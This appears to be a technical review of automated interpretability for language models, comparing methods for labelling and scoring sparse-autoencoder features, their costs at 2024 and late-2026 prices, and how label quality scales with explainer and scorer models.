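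This scoring can reward a broad label over a narrow one, as the "stop" feature shows. Suppose half its activating snippets contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop", and the random snippets do not contain "stop". With the narrow label, the scorer misses the 50 "won't stop" snippets and gets the other 150 right, for a score of 0.75. With the broad label, it gets all 200 right, for a score of 1.0. If the 100 random snippets instead contained phrases like "bus stop", the narrow label would still score 0.75, but the broad one would drop to 0.50. Texts that resemble a feature's activating texts but do not activate it are called hard negatives. Paulo and colleagues suggest collecting them from features with similar directions in the dictionary, but their main results use random snippets.

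Detection also doesn't test where in the snippet the feature is active, but fuzzing does. The scorer receives snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. In EleutherAI's original version, each decile supplied five snippets with the active tokens marked and two with a typical number of randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program faulty input to find its weaknesses.

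A label that identifies the right kind of word but not the right context can pass this test, because the marks show the scorer which word to consider. Wrongly marked snippets are also difficult to design well. EleutherAI reported that its scorer "utterly fails" to recognise them, possibly because the task was too hard. They can also be too easy to recognise. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) points out that in fuzzing data stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small, the strongest activation is always on the ninth of 17 tokens, while a random sampler places the marks in the wrongly marked snippets. The position of a mark can therefore reveal whether it is correct.

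### Surprisal and embedding

Two further methods use no yes-or-no questions. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The base model reads the label as a heading, and the method measures how probable it then finds a snippet $x$. The information value of the label $z$ is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where $\tilde z$ is the uninformative heading "Various unrelated sentences". A heading about banks, for instance, should make a snippet about deposit insurance less surprising. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating snippet has a higher information value than a randomly chosen inactive one, a measure that statisticians call the AUROC. A useless label gets 0.5.

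In surprisal scoring, the probabilities come from the scorer, not the subject model, so the score depends only on the texts in which the feature is active. Feldhus and Kopf therefore seem mistaken to group it with methods that test a feature's effect on the subject model's output.

Embedding scoring uses a small model of 400 million parameters to convert the label and each snippet into vectors, then ranks the snippets by their cosine similarity to the label. The score is again the AUROC. This is the fastest method, and a model of 7 billion parameters did not do significantly better. Its weakness is that it measures similarity in topic. One Gemma feature activates on the word "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer repeatedly found the right word, but 0.43 on embedding, because passages about construction costs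 or potato bread do not resemble a description of conjunctions. Another label, about verbs and prepositions of movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the passages mentioned movement, but the simulation scorer picked the wrong words.

### Intervention scoring

Some features have no simple pattern in the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B whose label scored only 0.6 on detection. When they increased its activation, the model produced words related to reputation. They call this an output feature, and they suspect that labels often score low on the other methods because they describe output features.

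To label such a feature, their pipeline takes ten prompts, cuts each off at the first token where the feature is active, and increases the feature's activation there. The explainer is then given the next tokens that became more probable. In one example, "4", "10" and "40" become more likely after the prompt "Given 4x is less than 10,", "one" becomes more likely after other prompts, and the label is "numbers".

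The scorer then reads short continuations that the subject model wrote with and without the intervention. After each one comes the phrase "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the method measures how probable the scorer finds the label as the next words. The intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

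where $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of the model's normal continuations, $G_I(x)$ is the distribution under the intervention $I$, and $z$ is the label. If the intervention typically raises the label's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then $S = \ln 10$, or about 2.3.

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to describe, because the model repeats the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Comparisons are therefore fair only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, and they adjust each intervention until its strength is within about 10% of a target. At equal strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than random directions, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features.

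Intervention scores were low in early layers, whose effects on the output are less direct. The score also doesn't measure whether a label predicts when the feature is active, so a label that perfectly describes a feature's effect may not help an investigator predict which conversations will trigger it.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues applied five of the methods to the same 800 labels from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the labels, regardless of the size of the differences in score. The last row compares each method with human ratings of 81 labels.

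| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Human ratings | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree well, and both depend on finding the right token. Embedding and surprisal scores agree even better, and both depend on recognising the right kind of passage. Agreement between the two pairs is poor, as low as 0.15 for simulation and surprisal, and detection falls between them. Reporting a single score for a label's quality therefore involves an unstated choice about what the label is for. Intervention scores differ from all of these and have a slight negative correlation with fuzzing.

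The label for one feature in layer 8 scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It reads "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about a formal or descriptive tone. Most of the feature's activations are on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because" or "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer correctly marks "is" as fitting the label when the word is in brackets, but marks the same passages as not containing the feature when the brackets are removed. It also marks some passages that do not activate the feature as containing it, including one about a neuroscientist who "calls the research a technologic tour de force".

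The label identifies the right kind of word, and it would look excellent judged by its fuzzing score alone. But it is almost no help in telling which passages contain the feature, since nearly every English passage has a linking verb. Its score of 0.43 on that task is slightly worse than guessing. The remark about tone may have lowered the score by leading the scorer to pick formal passages where the feature is inactive.

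Human raters saw a label next to a text and chose one of four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". Each label's rating is an average over at least five of the 700 texts. With only 81 labels, the margin of error on each correlation is between 0.1 and 0.2, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection may be chance. Its lead over embedding and surprisal is too large to be chance. However, the top option on the scale is about tokens, which is roughly what fuzzing measures, and the ratings might have agreed more with a different method if raters had judged whole passages.

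Other comparisons with people are more favourable to automatic scorers, though they are also small. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) had three annotators do the scorer's job on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. This could happen if most predictions were easy and the differences between labels depended on the few hard ones.

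A low score may also mean that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) distinguishes this from a bad label by testing features without labels. In its intruder test, a person or a language model looks at several texts and picks the one that does not activate the feature. Results from people and language models correlated at 0.84. The models' results also correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, which suggests that much of the variation in fuzzing scores comes from the features rather than from how well the explainer described them.

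### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

All the labels described so far, except those for interventions, depend on a search through text. EleutherAI describes a feature in the small model Pythia that activates on unrelated function words and punctuation, so the explainer had no pattern to summarise. The feature promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer could label it once it was given that list. Paulo and colleagues argue that such cases may become more important as subject models improve. To describe a feature by its inputs, the explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, which is harder in a more capable model, while the feature's effect on the output may remain simple.

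Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to label a feature from its output side. The simpler one, VocabProj, does not run the subject model at all. Every language model ends with an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the last residual-stream vector into one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. VocabProj applies this matrix directly to the feature's direction $v_f$:

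$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before this step. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The explainer receives the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label. For an SAE feature, $v_f$ should be the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the residual stream. In a small test, the encoder direction, which detects the feature, generally gave worse labels.

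VocabProj skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it misses any effect that depends on them. The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers by steering the model, which means holding the feature's activation at a chosen value. It runs 32 random prompts of 32 tokens through the model, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer receives the 20 tokens at each end of the list ranked by this change. Neither method has to search for texts that activate the feature, so both use less than a hundredth of the computation of the usual search.

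What activates a feature can be quite different from what it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on passages about bidding and competition and promotes the word "war". An input label would mention offers in a competitive setting and an output label would mention war, but the feature makes sense only when we combine them, as in "bidding war" or "culture war". The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, counting only labels that passed both tests below. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that fitted together, for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13 the labels had no clear relation.

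For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the subject model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers steer it, once with the labeled feature and once with each of two random features. A judge model then tries to pick the set of continuations that matches the label, and would succeed a third of the time by guessing. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, input test first, as reported by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The margins of error are about two or three points.

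| Source of the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream features | Gemma 2 2B, MLP features | Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
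| One label from all the data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Labels from activating texts always did better on the input test, and output-centric labels usually did better on the output test. The paper's general conclusion doesn't mention an exception for Llama's residual-stream features, where labels from activating texts beat VocabProj on the output test by nearly eight points and tied with TokenChange. For SAE features, giving the explainer all the data raised the input score above that of activating texts alone, so information about outputs also helps predict inputs. But the baseline was weak because it used only the five most strongly activating texts, while Paulo and colleagues used 40 snippets.

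The input test is also easy to pass. If a feature responds to dogs, the label "animals" passes as long as one of the five sentences mentions a dog. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* includes differences in average activation among the measures that fail its sanity checks. The test probably also explains part of the neurons' high input scores. When an SAE feature's label is wrong, the feature is usually at zero on both sets of sentences, which counts as a failure. But a neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a useless label would pass about half the time.

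Output-centric labels can also help find text that activates features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had no known activating text. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences to fit the output-centric labels, and they built another 1,450 prompts from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Of these features, 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLPs activated on at least one prompt. One feature that promotes words about games and players activated on a line about player choices and branching narratives. In most cases, however, the prompt that worked was a single token after the start-of-text marker, which shows that the feature can activate but not that it ever does so in ordinary use.

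A label made from vocabulary tokens cannot easily describe a feature that tracks something other than words, such as position in a text. VocabProj is also less accurate in early layers, where more computation remains between the feature and the output. Later work tends to keep both input and output labels. *From Input to Output* (2026) adds a third label that describes the feature's function, and scores the three together. On 40 features, its assessment of whether the functional label was plausible matched one human annotator's 38 times and another's 37 times.

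## What each label costs to write and to check

Model providers charge by the token, with one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests labels written in a structured pattern language, gives the cost of writing one label as

$$w = p_{\text{write}}\, n_{\text{label}} + p_{\text{read}}\,(n_{\text{fixed}} + n_{\text{unit}})$$

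Here $p_{\text{read}}$ and $p_{\text{write}}$ are the two prices, and $n_{\text{label}}$, $n_{\text{fixed}}$ and $n_{\text{unit}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the label, in the instructions and worked examples, and in the unit's snippets, respectively. The cost of a check has the same form, except that a check usually takes many calls.

Most of the money goes on input tokens, because a label is much shorter than the prompt. *Semantic Regexes* estimates that labelling one set of GPT-2 features would cost about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o is more expensive because its tokens cost about 17 times as much, at $2.50 per million for input against $0.15.

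### The estimates of 2024

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Nearly all of the saving came from cheaper scoring. Claude read 963 tokens and wrote 30 for each label, so a million labels cost $3,400 to write. Scoring a million features by simulation added $96,000, while scoring them by detection or fuzzing added $2,540.

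These scoring costs are for testing each label on five snippets. Writing and testing labels for 1.5 million features this way costs about $8,900, so the $8,500 estimate seems to include a test of that size. Testing each label on 100 snippets would have taken twenty calls per feature instead of one and raised the total to about $81,000.

### Writing and checking at the same price

Paulo and colleagues later published token counts for a full test on 100 snippets. The repeated tokens in the table are instructions and examples that are the same in every call.

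| Check | Input tokens per feature | Of these, repeated | Output tokens | Llama 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

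Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at about $50 per 100,000 features. All-at-once simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models do not release. Simulation with Claude therefore has to run token by token, which costs more than 300 times as much as fuzzing with Llama. Paulo and colleagues consider it fair to compare across the two models because Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama but similar fuzzing and detection scores.

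The same paper's estimate of $200 for writing a million labels is based on a lower token price than the table's. Every Llama figure in the table works out at about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, $200 buys fewer than 600 tokens per label, but the explainer's 40 snippets of 32 tokens come to 1,280. With some 400 tokens of instructions, as in EleutherAI's 2024 prompt, a label takes about 1,700 tokens and a million labels cost about $580. Detection then costs ten times as much as writing, not nearly thirty times as the published figures suggest. Running both detection and fuzzing costs about 22 times as much as writing. Including the activation strengths listed under each snippet would make writing slightly more expensive and these ratios slightly smaller.

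Caching would narrow the gap further. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and 70% of detection's input is repeated. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the provider caches prompts this short, detection would cost about five times as much as writing the label.

### Cheaper and dearer scorers

Checking accounts for most of the cost, so the obvious way to save money is to use a smaller scorer. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' ratings of whether texts expressed a labelled concept with GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o found the concept absent from about 243,000 texts and clearly present in about 20,000. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the first group and 79% of the second. Llama 3.1 8B agreed on more of the texts where the concept was present (86%) but on only 82% of those without it. It therefore disagreed with GPT-4o on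 about 44,000 texts that GPT-4o judged to lack the concept, more than twice the number GPT-4o judged to clearly contain it. Puri and colleagues advise against using anything smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

Scorers that reason before answering raise the cost. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured costs for a model that predicts protein structure. The judge wrote between 350 and 470 tokens per trial on average, whereas a detection call needs about a dozen. Judging all 2,048 features of one dictionary would cost roughly $420, or $0.21 each, which is 35 times the price of detection with Llama 70B. Judging only the features that reappear in independently trained dictionaries would cost $43, but this requires training the extra dictionaries.

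### Many candidates, and agents

Writing labels can also cost more than checking them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce report labelling all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron. A neuron can take large positive or large negative values, so each one needed a label for both polarities. For each label, the explainer wrote 25 candidates and a scorer picked the best, which makes 50 candidates per neuron and about 23 million in all.

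The explainer read 50.8 billion tokens and wrote 0.6 billion, which cost $15,951. That is exactly twice GPT-4o mini's list price, presumably because Transluce used a fine-tuned version. Simulation took 2,891 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs) and cost $5,174, a quarter of the total. It cost so little because the scorer was a small model trained for the task, which needs no instructions and predicts a whole text's activations in one pass. It cost about $226 to score a million candidates on 25 texts each. At the rates in the table above, all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B would cost $9,000 for the same number of shorter snippets.

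Choi and colleagues used those scores to choose among candidate labels, so the scores are not an independent check of the labels chosen. Scoring all the final labels on fresh text would have taken another 116 GPU hours, or about $210 at the same rate. They cited the cost and did this only for small samples.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses an expensive model to write labels and a cheaper one to check them. GPT-5.2 reads about 4,000 tokens and writes 200 to label a feature, and GPT-5 mini then reads 22,650 and writes 4,000 to check the label. Checking takes about six times as many tokens as labeling but accounts for a little under 60% of the total cost, which is $0.0235 per feature. At that rate, labeling and checking all 524,288 features for Llama 3.2 1B would cost about $12,300. The paper instead labels only the features that matter most for a given set of prompts. For 2,000 prompts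 of one type, it labeled about 4,400 features for $103.

Agents, which test their own labels by experiment and then revise them, use far more tokens. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) made 13 calls and used about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with 727 tokens for a one-shot label. With GPT-4o mini, the agent cost $0.0061 per feature and the one-shot label cost $0.0002. The paper projects that the agent would cost $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, at an assumed price of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But the same projection gives $0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the measured cost, so a figure near $0.41 is more realistic for GPT-5.4.

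Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature for an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent used tools to search for activating text, steer the subject model and score its own drafts. A long run used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens.

### Labelling 34 million features

At these rates, labelling or checking all 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would cost the following.

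| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 34 million |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot label, published rate | $0.0002 | $7,000 |
| One-shot label, at the token price used for scoring | $0.0006 | $20,000 |
| Detection on 100 snippets, Llama 70B | $0.0059 | $200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 label with GPT-5 mini checks | $0.0235 | $800,000 |
| Best of 25 candidates for each of two polarities | $0.046 | $1.6 million |
| Token-by-token simulation, Llama 70B | $0.187 | $6.4 million |
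| Agent with tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $13 million to $58 million |

Only about 12 million of these features were live, so skipping the dead ones would cut the cost to roughly a third. The best-of-25 figure should also be halved for an SAE, because its features are never negative and so have only one polarity.

People are slower but don't always cost more. The expert who wrote labels for Choi and colleagues needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron, including the time to score and revise about three drafts. At that speed, 34 million labels would take two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. An agent that costs $1.70 per feature costs as much as a person working at this speed for $28 an hour, but a lab can run thousands of copies of the agent at once.

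### Prices in late 2026

Luna is the cheapest GPT-6 model that OpenAI lists, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The most expensive, Astra, costs $10 and $50. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. OpenAI halves its prices for work that can wait to be run in batches, and so does Anthropic on its rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The calculations below assume that Fable 5.2 gets the same discount, that writing a label takes 1,700 input tokens and 30 output tokens, and that detection takes 17,000 and 240.

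| Explainer and scorer | Writing 34 million labels | Checking them by detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna for both | $3,100 | $31,000 | $34,000 |
| Fable 5.2 writes, Luna checks | $250,000 | $31,000 | $280,000 |
| Fable 5.2 for both | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $2.7 million |

One of the strongest models available could therefore label every feature in this dictionary for about $250,000. For about $290,000, Luna could write 25 candidate labels per feature (about $100,000) and a trained scorer could choose among them (another $190,000 at Transluce's 2024 rate).

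The table assumes that the models answer without reasoning first. If Fable reasoned for 500 tokens before writing each label, writing would cost another $340,000. If it reasoned for as long in each of the twenty detection calls, checking would cost another $6.8 million.

List prices have not fallen nearly enough to offset a tenfold increase in the number of features. Luna's input tokens cost a third less than GPT-4o mini's did, and its output tokens cost a sixth less. At the expensive end, Astra costs four times as much as GPT-4o did for input and five times as much for output. A lab that always uses the best explainer now pays more per label than it did in 2024, but one that only wants labels as good as GPT-4o's can probably pay less by using a much cheaper model.

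### Costs outside the labelling budget

Most of these figures leave out the compute needed to find the snippets. Choi and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. If an A100 performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $1.79 an hour, the rate Transluce paid, collecting the activations cost roughly $1,000, or 5% of the labelling bill.

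An SAE with a very large dictionary needs more compute than the subject model. If we again treat Claude 3 Sonnet as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an encoder with 34 million features takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, four times as many as a full pass through the model. The rarest concepts in that dictionary occur about once in 12 million tokens, so finding 140 snippets for each, 40 for the explainer and 100 for detection, takes about 1.7 billion tokens. This is 170 times the sample Paulo and colleagues used, but finding the snippets would still cost only about $5,000.

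The cost of a full scan grows with the square of the number of features, because a wider dictionary needs more computation per token and rarer features need more text. For a billion live features, the scan would cost about $11 million, while writing and checking the labels with Luna would cost about $1 million. The agent in *From Input to Output* avoids a full scan by testing features on short pieces of text as needed. A lab could also save snippets while it trains the SAE, since training already processes far more text than the scan requires.

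Training the dictionary costs more than writing or checking the labels. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. Training the 34-million-feature dictionary on the same amount of text would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or $670,000 at the A100 rate, though code that exploits the sparsity of the features would need fewer operations. By the same method, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, would cost $31 million. Training a 34-million-feature dictionary for each of the model's 80 layers would cost $53 million, more than training the model, as Templeton and colleagues expected.

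The subject model's training cost does not depend on how many features researchers look for. Labelling costs rise in proportion to the number of features, and SAE training costs rise faster, about 45-fold for every tenfold increase in features if the trend for GPT-4 holds. A single-layer dictionary of 340 million features would then cost about $30 million to train. Labelling its features with agents, at $0.39 or more each, would cost at least $130 million, but Luna could write and check one-shot labels for all of them for about $340,000.

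## How label quality changes with explainer size and subject size

At late-2026 prices, Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 80 times as much as Luna to write the same set of labels. Nobody has published a comparison of their labels, but tests of older models suggest that Fable's would be modestly better. Label scores rise quickly from the smallest explainers to medium-sized ones and slowly after that. Changing the subject model or its dictionary can raise or lower scores by more.

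### Stronger explainers

Bills and colleagues tested explainers of several sizes in 2023. Atkinson and Feucht summarise the result by saying that labels improved slowly as explainers got larger, and even GPT-4's labels scored below those of human contractors.

EleutherAI ran a similar comparison in 2024 on SAE features of GPT-2. Several models wrote labels for 350 features, and one team member wrote labels for 35. Better models wrote better labels, and the human labels were similar to the models', though 35 features leave a wide margin of error. EleutherAI noted that people don't necessarily write labels with fuzzing and detection in mind, so labels that people find good may need a different scoring method.

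The table gives median scores from Paulo and colleagues for features of Gemma 2 9B. The human labels and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
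| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to saturate, since Claude does little better than Llama 70B. However, they tuned their prompts for Llama and think Claude might have done better with prompts of its own. Simulation scores, which require the scorer to predict individual tokens, also look less saturated than the others. On simulation, the human labels score 0.06 higher than Claude's, a larger gap than the one between Claude and the 8B model, so there seems to be room for improvement.

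Puri and colleagues compared six explainers on about a thousand features of Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator throughout. They used four measures:

- Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to produce activating text. The evaluator writes texts that fit the label, and the measure compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text. The score is $|2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1|$, which is 0 when the two sets of activations are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely.
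- Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing texts, which the evaluator has rated as containing the labelled concept or not. Texts that contain it only partially do not count.
- Purity is the average precision on those rated texts. It is low if the feature also activates strongly on texts without the concept.
- Faithfulness tests the feature's effect on the output. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share that steering can achieve, the score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or 0 if steering doesn't help.

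| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The largest gain is from 1B to 3B, partly because the 1B model often failed to follow the required answer format. Above 3B, the gains are steady but small. Changing the prompt can matter as much as using a stronger explainer. Going from no worked examples to twenty raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as replacing Llama 70B with GPT-4o. Puri and colleagues' labels had a clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's labels of the same features. The two methods differed only in their prompts and text preparation, but Puri and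 colleagues had used these same measures to refine their prompts. Choosing among several candidate labels or fine-tuning the explainer can also raise scores.

Faithfulness hardly changes between the 3B explainer and GPT-4o, which makes sense because the explainers saw only text that activates the feature. Changing the evidence helped more than using a larger explainer. In a separate comparison, lists of the tokens a feature promotes scored 0.29 on faithfulness, compared with 0.21 for labels based on activating text.

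### Stronger scorers

A stronger scorer can raise a label's score without any change to the label. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same labels and reported the median results.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Scores differ about as much between scorer models as between explainer models. A lab that uses one model as both explainer and scorer and then upgrades it would therefore see scores rise even if the new model wrote the same labels as the old one.

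The 8B model's fuzzing and detection results are the same here as in the comparison of explainers, including the upper and lower quartiles. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so one table may contain the other's data by mistake. Puri and colleagues' figures are safer evidence that a 70B explainer beats an 8B one.

Claude's higher simulation scores seem to reflect better measurement rather than leniency. On 100 features, replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the simulation scorer raised the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Bills and colleagues also found that larger models were better at simulation, though still worse than people. EleutherAI found that large and small scorers rank labels similarly, so a lab could estimate a correction from a sample and keep using the cheaper model.

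A weak scorer can also hide an explainer's progress. Suppose a label would classify a fraction $a$ of snippets correctly if the scorer always applied it properly, but the scorer makes random mistakes on a fraction $e$ of them. The measured score is then

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If the scorer makes random mistakes at a rate of $e = 0.15$, labels that should score 0.95 and 0.80 score 0.815 and 0.71, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. Random mistakes at this rate could not reduce a large gap to the one-point differences between Claude's labels and Llama 70B's. That would happen only if the scorer failed specifically on the distinctions that make the better label better.

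The test may not measure those distinctions. As the "stop" example showed, precision does little to raise a detection score when the inactive snippets are random, so an explainer that writes more precise labels may score no higher. Clarity does depend on precision, and Puri and colleagues' clarity scores kept rising with stronger explainers, from 0.54 for Llama 70B to 0.61 for GPT-4o. The plateau that Paulo and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to how they scored the labels.

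### Noise and newer models

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers, with Gemini Flash as the scorer for both. Gemini's labels for Pythia-160M features averaged 0.740 on simulation and 0.643 on detection, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.753 and 0.637. With fewer than 300 features, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The two models are also too similar in ability for the comparison to show much about the value of a stronger explainer.

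In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the random draw of examples accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores, while the choice of explainer accounted for about 5%. Across five draws from the same corpus, the average simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. For one feature, five nearly identical labels scored anywhere from −0.18 to 0.73. Average detection scores varied much less, from 0.61 to 0.63.

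Explainers with similar average scores can still score differently on individual features. The paper measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Across explainers, this correlation was 0.75 to 0.85 for detection, depending on the subject model, but only 0.44 to 0.57 for simulation and 0.13 to 0.30 for fuzzing. Two explainers with equal average fuzzing scores may therefore give an investigator quite different lists of well-understood features. A fair comparison needs several draws, the same ones for every explainer.

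Most studies that use explainers from 2025 and 2026 were not designed to measure how explainer strength affects label quality. *SAGE* (2025) uses GPT-5 both for its agent and for the one-shot labels it compares the agent with, so it tests the method, not the model's strength. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares its own trained explainers with baselines that include labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. Neither tests increasingly strong explainers under fixed conditions, so any estimate of what Fable 5.2 would add is an extrapolation from models about two years older.

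### How many failures are the explainer's fault

A better explainer can improve a feature's label only if the old one missed something. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to assess the labels of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers had 20 activating examples and three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If the labels were wrong, the researchers decided whether the explainers had missed a pattern or the feature had no coherent pattern to describe.

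| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Explainers missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| No coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

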